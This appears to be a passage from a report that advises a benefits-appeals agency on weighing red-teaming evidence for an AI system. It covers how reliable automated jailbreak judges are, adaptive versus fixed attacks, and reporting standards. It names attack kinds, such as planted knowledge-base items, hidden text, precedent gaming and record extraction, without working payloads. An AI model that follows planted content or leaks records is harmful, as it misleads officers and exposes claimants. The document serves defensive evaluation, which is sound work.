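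*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority verdicts of human raters on 596 responses. Three general language models had precision between 81% and 94%, but their recall ranged from 6% to 65%. The same responses could therefore yield a high or very low success rate, depending on the judge. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the real successes, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was not a success.

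*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges did even worse on responses to jailbreaks, where they were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for precision. Using a panel of judges did not solve the problem, because the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. However, people had labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The judges would probably do better on a full set of responses.

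If α is the true success rate, r the judge's recall and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is on average

rα + f(1 − α)

Suppose 30 of 200 attacks succeed, and the judge flags 80% of successes (r) and 10% of failures (f). It then flags 24 of the 30 successes and 17 of the 170 failures, so the measured rate is 41/200, or 20.5%. Multiplying by precision (24/41) removes the false alarms and gives 12%, which is too low because the judge missed six successes. Dividing that by recall (80%) gives the true rate of 15%. To estimate precision and recall, people have to label random samples of both flagged and unflagged cases.

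They also need a separate sample for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge makes different kinds of errors on each system, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%. An agency could reject the better supplier because of such a gap.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on the operations of Microsoft's own red team. The team found AI judges adequate for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialist fields such as medicine, where it turned to experts. Benefits law is probably closer to medicine, so experienced appeals officers should check the AI judge's verdicts.

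### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks that someone wrote before seeing the system. When red teamers developed attacks specifically for the model CAISI was testing, the highest success rate rose from 11% to 81%.

A supplier's low score on a published test set shows mainly that known attacks fail. Fixed sets are still useful after an update, because running the same attacks on the old and new versions can show whether the update made anything worse. For a first assessment, the agency should ask whether the testers knew about the defences, whether they could revise their attacks, and how long they had.

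### Which evidence suits which attack

Benchmarks are easy to repeat and run the same tests on many models, so they can help an agency shortlist models. But as Bullwinkel and colleagues argue, benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team can look for new ones in the setting where people will use the system. In one of their tests, an outdated component of a video-processing application let an attacker reach internal resources, a flaw that no test of the model alone would have found.

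A test on the live system, or on a full copy of it, includes such components and can also include the officers. Majumdar and colleagues want testers to look beyond immediate outputs to slower effects, such as changes in users' behaviour. Officers might check drafts carefully in the first month and sign them quickly by the sixth, and a two-week exercise would miss this. Majumdar and colleagues argue from experience in other fields, not from a comparison of methods, but their argument supports repeating the officer trials after the system has been in use for some time.

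Human competitions draw on more ingenuity than one agency can hire. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes one in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against agents based on 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round, so a buyer should prefer tests that began with a resistant model. The success rates depend on how hard participants tried and what the organisers rewarded, and cannot predict how often claimants will attack.

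Incident records, including the court cases on hidden text, show what people do outside the laboratory, but not how often attacks succeed. Organisations may leave failures unrecorded to protect their reputations. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China and found that some risks to vulnerable users went unnoticed until after a product's release. A lack of recorded failures before launch is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe for those users.

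A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks that nobody has thought of. The majority vote over retrieved passages has such a proof, but it holds only if the attacker controls few enough of them. It is harder to guarantee that a model won't produce a harmful output. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some prompt will elicit it. Proofs are more promising for the software around the model, such as the access rules that determine which records it receives.

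| Category | Most useful evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Context manipulation | Tests on the agency's own system by people who can adapt their attacks | The result depends on the parser, retriever, model and officer together, and attackers can write whatever they like |
| Precedent gaming | Tests that remove or select cases in a copy of the agency's own store | A filer's influence depends on which other cases are stored, and incident records are unlikely to show it because each filing is legitimate |
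| Extraction | Proof that the software applies access rules before retrieval, plus tests from each role's account | One leaked record can do serious harm, so a low average rate isn't enough |
| Degradation | Timed tests of the whole service, compared with its operating logs | Harm depends on queues, caps and staffing, and the service can record refusals and delays automatically |

Benchmarks can add to the evidence on extraction by showing which models copy retrieved text most readily. The proofs by Dutz and colleagues about precedent gaming show only what is possible in principle.

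### What a report has to state

Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents on leading AI models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. A buyer can avoid this problem by building on Xu and colleagues' reporting card and writing these details into the contract:

- The threat model, in enough detail to exclude some attackers. "A claimant who can upload documents and receives one letter" is usable, while "an external attacker" is not.
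- The versions of the model, retriever, instructions and filters, and the date of the knowledge-base copy.
- The number of trials, what counts as one, how many are variants of the same document, and how many tries the attacker had. The instructions to the testers belong here too.
- The success condition, fixed before testing, with the error rates of any AI judge.
- The baseline from the same cases without an attack, and the result on a deliberately weakened copy.
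- The failures, including the stage at which each attack stopped and any runs that the testers discarded. Feffer and colleagues, for example, disclose that 20,812 of their 22,500 attacks gave usable results.
- The write paths that nobody tested, and the reason for each omission.

Majumdar and colleagues add that organisations should track each finding until they have fixed it, check that the fix has not caused a new problem, and keep watching for changes in behaviour. They also propose standard templates for reporting flaws, so that other users of the same model or component can learn about the flaws. The appeals agency could ask its supplier to pass on reports from other customers.

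A usable summary of the test of 200 planted items might read: "We planted one false item for each of 200 appeals in a copy of the knowledge base dated 2 March. Thirty decisions changed in the attacker's favour (15%; 95% interval 11% to 21%), and 24 of those depended on the retriever accepting unapproved notes. We did not test claimants' uploads or the supplier's access." An officer with no training in statistics could see from the last sentence that the result does not cover uploads, which any claimant can make.
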